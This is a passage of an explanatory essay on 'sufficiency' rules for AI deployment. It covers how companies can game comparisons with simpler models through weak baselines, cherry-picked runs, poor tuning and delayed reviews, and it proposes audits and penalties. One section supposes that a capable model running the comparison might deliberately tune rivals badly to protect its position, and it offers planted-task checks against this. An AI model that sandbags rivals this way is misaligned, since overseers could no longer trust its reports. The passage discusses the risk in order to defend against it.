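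The same kind of luck could determine the result of a sufficiency test. Suppose a small model and a frontier model both have a true success rate of 90%, and a company compares them on ten separate sets of 400 tasks. On the set where the frontier model's lead is largest, that lead will average about 3.3 points, which exceeds a three-point margin.

A company can also game a relative bar by inflating the frontier model's score. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the Arena let a few companies, including Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions privately and publish only the best score. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. A true lead of that size would mean winning about 64% of comparisons. Experiments on the real site confirmed that submitting several versions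 helps even when they are identical.

Companies should therefore register the measures, the margin and the source of the test data in advance. In *D-Hacking*, Black and colleagues also propose that companies record every analysis they run, so that an auditor can see how many preceded the reported one. Registration alone is weak if the company already has the data, because it can run the tests privately and then register the one whose result it prefers. An auditor can prevent this by drawing new tasks after the company registers.

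### Weak rivals

The easiest way for a developer to game the rule is to test only weak simpler models and report that none suffices. Scientists often make similar comparisons, even when no licence depends on the result.

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed research that uses machine learning to solve equations about fluids. Conventional numerical methods already solve these equations, so the main attraction of machine learning is speed. They judged that 60 (79%) of the 76 papers that claimed to beat a conventional method had compared against a weak baseline, meaning one that performed worse than it should have.

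The papers made two main mistakes. Some compared a fast but rough machine-learning method with a slow, very accurate conventional one, even though the conventional method would also be much faster at that lower accuracy. Others used an inefficient conventional method for comparison when a much better one existed.

McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger conventional methods, which beat machine learning in seven. One system that had seemed 24 times faster than the conventional method was ten times slower than the stronger one. Another was still faster, but by a factor of seven instead of 1,000. McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose influential papers on fairly simple problems, so the rate for the whole field could be higher or lower than seven in ten.

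The same study also found that, of 60 papers using a technique already known to be slower than conventional methods, only 8% compared the speeds in their abstracts. Of the 76 papers that claimed to outperform conventional methods, 80% did. A regulator that relied on published comparisons would therefore see most of the wins and few of the losses.

In a similar case from biology, several research groups have built large neural networks to predict how changing the activity of one or two genes affects the other genes in a cell. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven deep-learning models in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. Five were foundation models trained on data from very large numbers of cells. The simplest baseline predicted the effect of changing two genes by adding the effects of changing each one separately.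 All seven models had substantially larger errors than this sum. For single genes that had not been changed in the training data, none of the models tested consistently outperformed a linear model, or even the average of that data.

Earlier papers had reported much better results, perhaps partly because some of their comparisons were easy. In one, the researchers appear to have set up the linear model so that it predicted no change for any new gene. That model was certain to do badly, but a reader who saw only "linear model" in a results table would not know why.

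A later review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, reports that foundation models do better on some measures in newer benchmarks, and concludes that "the jury is still out". *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports another success for a simple method, on a related task. The review recommends choosing measures to suit the intended use, which in a sufficiency test is the task in the application.

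Poor tuning can also exaggerate a real advantage. Most developers train language models with AdamW, an optimizer, or procedure for adjusting a model's weights. Many papers have claimed that newer optimizers are 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that changing one setting in a widely used AdamW recipe doubled its speed on a small model. With every optimizer carefully tuned, the best newer ones were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 100 million weights, and only 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) concludes that the benefit is real but that its size depends strongly on how researchers run the test. If the rule sets a margin, the size of the measured advantage decides the outcome, and a frontier model that is two points better than a well-tuned small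 model can easily look five points better than a badly tuned one.

Wen and colleagues also show why comparing methods under identical settings can be unfair. Two similar optimizers worked best with very different values of one setting, about 0.6 and 0.1, so giving both the same value would handicap at least one. Using the same prompt for different language models can also put some of them at a disadvantage.

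The best remedy is to have the simpler model tuned by someone who wants it to succeed. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues did the equivalent for the complex models they criticised, by asking the original developers to review the researchers' code. One team sent a correction that made its own model perform worse, so the researchers kept their original code. In a sufficiency test, the makers of the simpler models could review the company's work or submit their own versions.

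A developer could also avoid finding a simpler model that suffices by testing on a small sample. According to *evalci* (2026), a two-point gap between language models is often small enough to be due to chance, even on a benchmark with a few thousand questions. In its analysis of one public leaderboard, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant. Using a small sample works only if the burden of proof is on the objector.

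### Replacing the model during the review

If a review takes four months and a company updates its model every three, the finished review never covers the version in use. Upstart, for example, made a routine update to its model before its monitor had finished searching for an alternative. Companies can also benefit from delay without changing anything, as the chemicals cases showed.

An absolute bar makes this tactic much less useful. If a small model does the job at the required level, it still does after the company updates its frontier model, so the regulator can finish the review and apply the result to every later version. With a relative bar, the update may have raised the standard, but the regulator could still treat the old result as valid until the company shows that the new version is better by more than the margin.

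### The incentive not to look

A company that sells a frontier-model service has good reason not to look for a simpler model, because if it finds one that suffices, it may lose permission to deploy its main product. A hospital that buys AI, by contrast, may be glad to find a cheaper option.

Suppose the company would lose profits of $V$ if it found a sufficient simpler model, that a search costs $c$, and that the chance of success is $q$. Searching then costs the company $c + qV$ on average. If it doesn't search, there is some chance $r$ that an outsider will find the model, if there is one to find, and the company will then lose its profits and pay a penalty $F$. Searching is the cheaper choice only if

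$$F > \frac{V + c/q}{r} - V.$$

Suppose $1 million in profits is at stake, a search for a simpler model costs $30,000 and has a 30% chance of success, and an outsider has a 50% chance of finding the model. The penalty then has to exceed $1.2 million. If the outsider's chance is 10%, the penalty has to exceed $10 million.

Searching can also create evidence against the company. Black and colleagues, in their paper on the legal duty to search, point out that if a lender finds a less discriminatory model and rejects it, a plaintiff might use that model to show that the lender knew of a better option, whereas a company that never looked has no such model in its files. Under their proposal, a court or regulator would assume that a company had failed in its duty unless it could show that it had a process for searching and for deciding when to adopt an alternative. The company would have to record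 why it stopped searching, and it could not cite money already spent on its preferred model as a reason to reject an alternative.

Under the proposal, the required effort would depend on the company's resources, what its competitors do and how serious the discrimination is. US federal agencies have since retreated from the doctrine behind it, but lawmakers could write a similar duty to search into a sufficiency rule. This would solve only part of the problem, because a company could still search badly. The rule would therefore need to penalise poor searches as well as missing ones, and regulators would need a way to recognise a poor search.

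### When a capable model runs the comparison

AI agents can already do much of the work of a search, such as writing prompts, adjusting settings and marking answers, but their results can have the same faults as those of human researchers. In *AutoTuneBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that tune the software used to run language models, the best version of one routine was 10.6 times as fast as a naive starting point but only 2.03 times as fast as a fair baseline. The benchmark now sets aside any speedup above tenfold for checking.

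Testing is more awkward when the capable model under review is used to evaluate the simpler ones. It may write prompts that work better for itself, or give higher marks to answers that resemble its own. If it has learned to protect its position, it could deliberately tune the simpler models badly. To an outsider, the results in each case would look the same as those of a simpler model that really can't do the job.

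Its help is much safer in finding a sufficient model than in showing that none exists. If the capable model produces a small model that appears to suffice, people can test that model on new tasks without trusting whoever made it. A failed search offers nothing similar to check. How much it proves depends on the chance $h$ that the search would have found a sufficient model if one existed. If the probability of one existing was $\pi$ beforehand, then after a failed search it is

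$$\frac{\pi(1-h)}{\pi(1-h) + (1-\pi)}.$$

Starting from 50%, a failed search lowers the probability to about 5% if $h$ is 95%, but only to 29% if $h$ is 60%.

An auditor can estimate $h$ by including tasks for which it already knows a sufficient simple model. If the search finds 12 of 20 such models, $h$ is about 60%. This check fails if the capable model can recognise the planted tasks and searches harder on them, so for important decisions a different model or a human team should repeat at least part of the search.

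### What the countermeasures would cost

Registering the criteria in advance takes little work, although it forces companies to decide what they need before they know what is available. Tuning every candidate equally takes more work. If eight candidates each get three days of an engineer's time, the company needs 24 working days before the formal test begins. A rule for when to stop tuning, with a cap on the total time, would avoid some of that work.

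Keeping the test data with the auditor protects against many of the tactics, but someone has to write or collect the tasks and mark the answers. For common tasks such as sorting emails, many companies could share the cost. The protection can also weaken over time, because models can come to fit even a hidden test set. Black and colleagues cite evidence of this in *D-Hacking*, and it presumably happens because developers keep the changes that raise their scores. The researchers suggest updating the set regularly or using several.

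A regulator could also reward outsiders who find a simpler model that suffices. If a search costs an outsider $20,000 and has a one-in-five chance of success, the reward has to exceed $100,000 for the search to be worthwhile. The company could put up the money as a deposit and get it back if nobody succeeds within a year. Outsiders can cheat too. Laufer and colleagues showed that a challenger can nearly always construct a model that looks better on existing data, so the auditor should score entries on hidden data. A hospital cannot publish its patients' records for such a contest, but it could let outsiders submit models to run on a secure computer.

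Together these measures could seriously burden small companies. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the EU's AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some AI systems. A sufficiency rule might cost more or less, but a fixed cost of this size would be 40% of a €1 million project and less than 1% of a €50 million one. Large companies can also afford the lawyers and repeated tests that gaming the rule requires. A public list of tested models would help, because a small company could adopt a listed model without running a search. Regulators could reserve the full procedure for tasks where mistakes or misuse would do serious harm.

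The rule could also become a formality even if everyone follows the procedure. To check for this, a regulator could choose a random 5% of approved applications each year and pay an expert team to repeat the search with stronger simple alternatives, much as McGreivy and Hakim did with published papers. If the team often found a simpler model that sufficed, the original searches were too weak. If it almost never found one, the regulator could drop some of the checks.

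### Audits due in 2027 and 2028

Some of these checks could be added to audits and assessments that are already due. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028. Those auditors could verify the training figures and capability scores that a regulator would use to rank models. They would be less able to judge whether a particular hospital needs a frontier model, because they audit the developer, not its customers.

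The EU's AI Act comes closer to regulating individual uses. Its requirements for high-risk systems, in areas such as education and lending, apply to some systems from 2 December 2027 and to others from 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Providers have to document how they designed and tested such a system, and a regulator could ask them to include which simpler models they tried, how they tuned each one and why they stopped. But the Act lets the providers of many high-risk systems assess their own compliance, so someone independent would still have to hold the test data.

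In the United States, Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that six large AI companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027. Those standards could require companies to keep a complete record of their tests, including unpublished ones. The commitments are voluntary, and neither they nor the two laws require anyone to show that a simpler model would not be enough.
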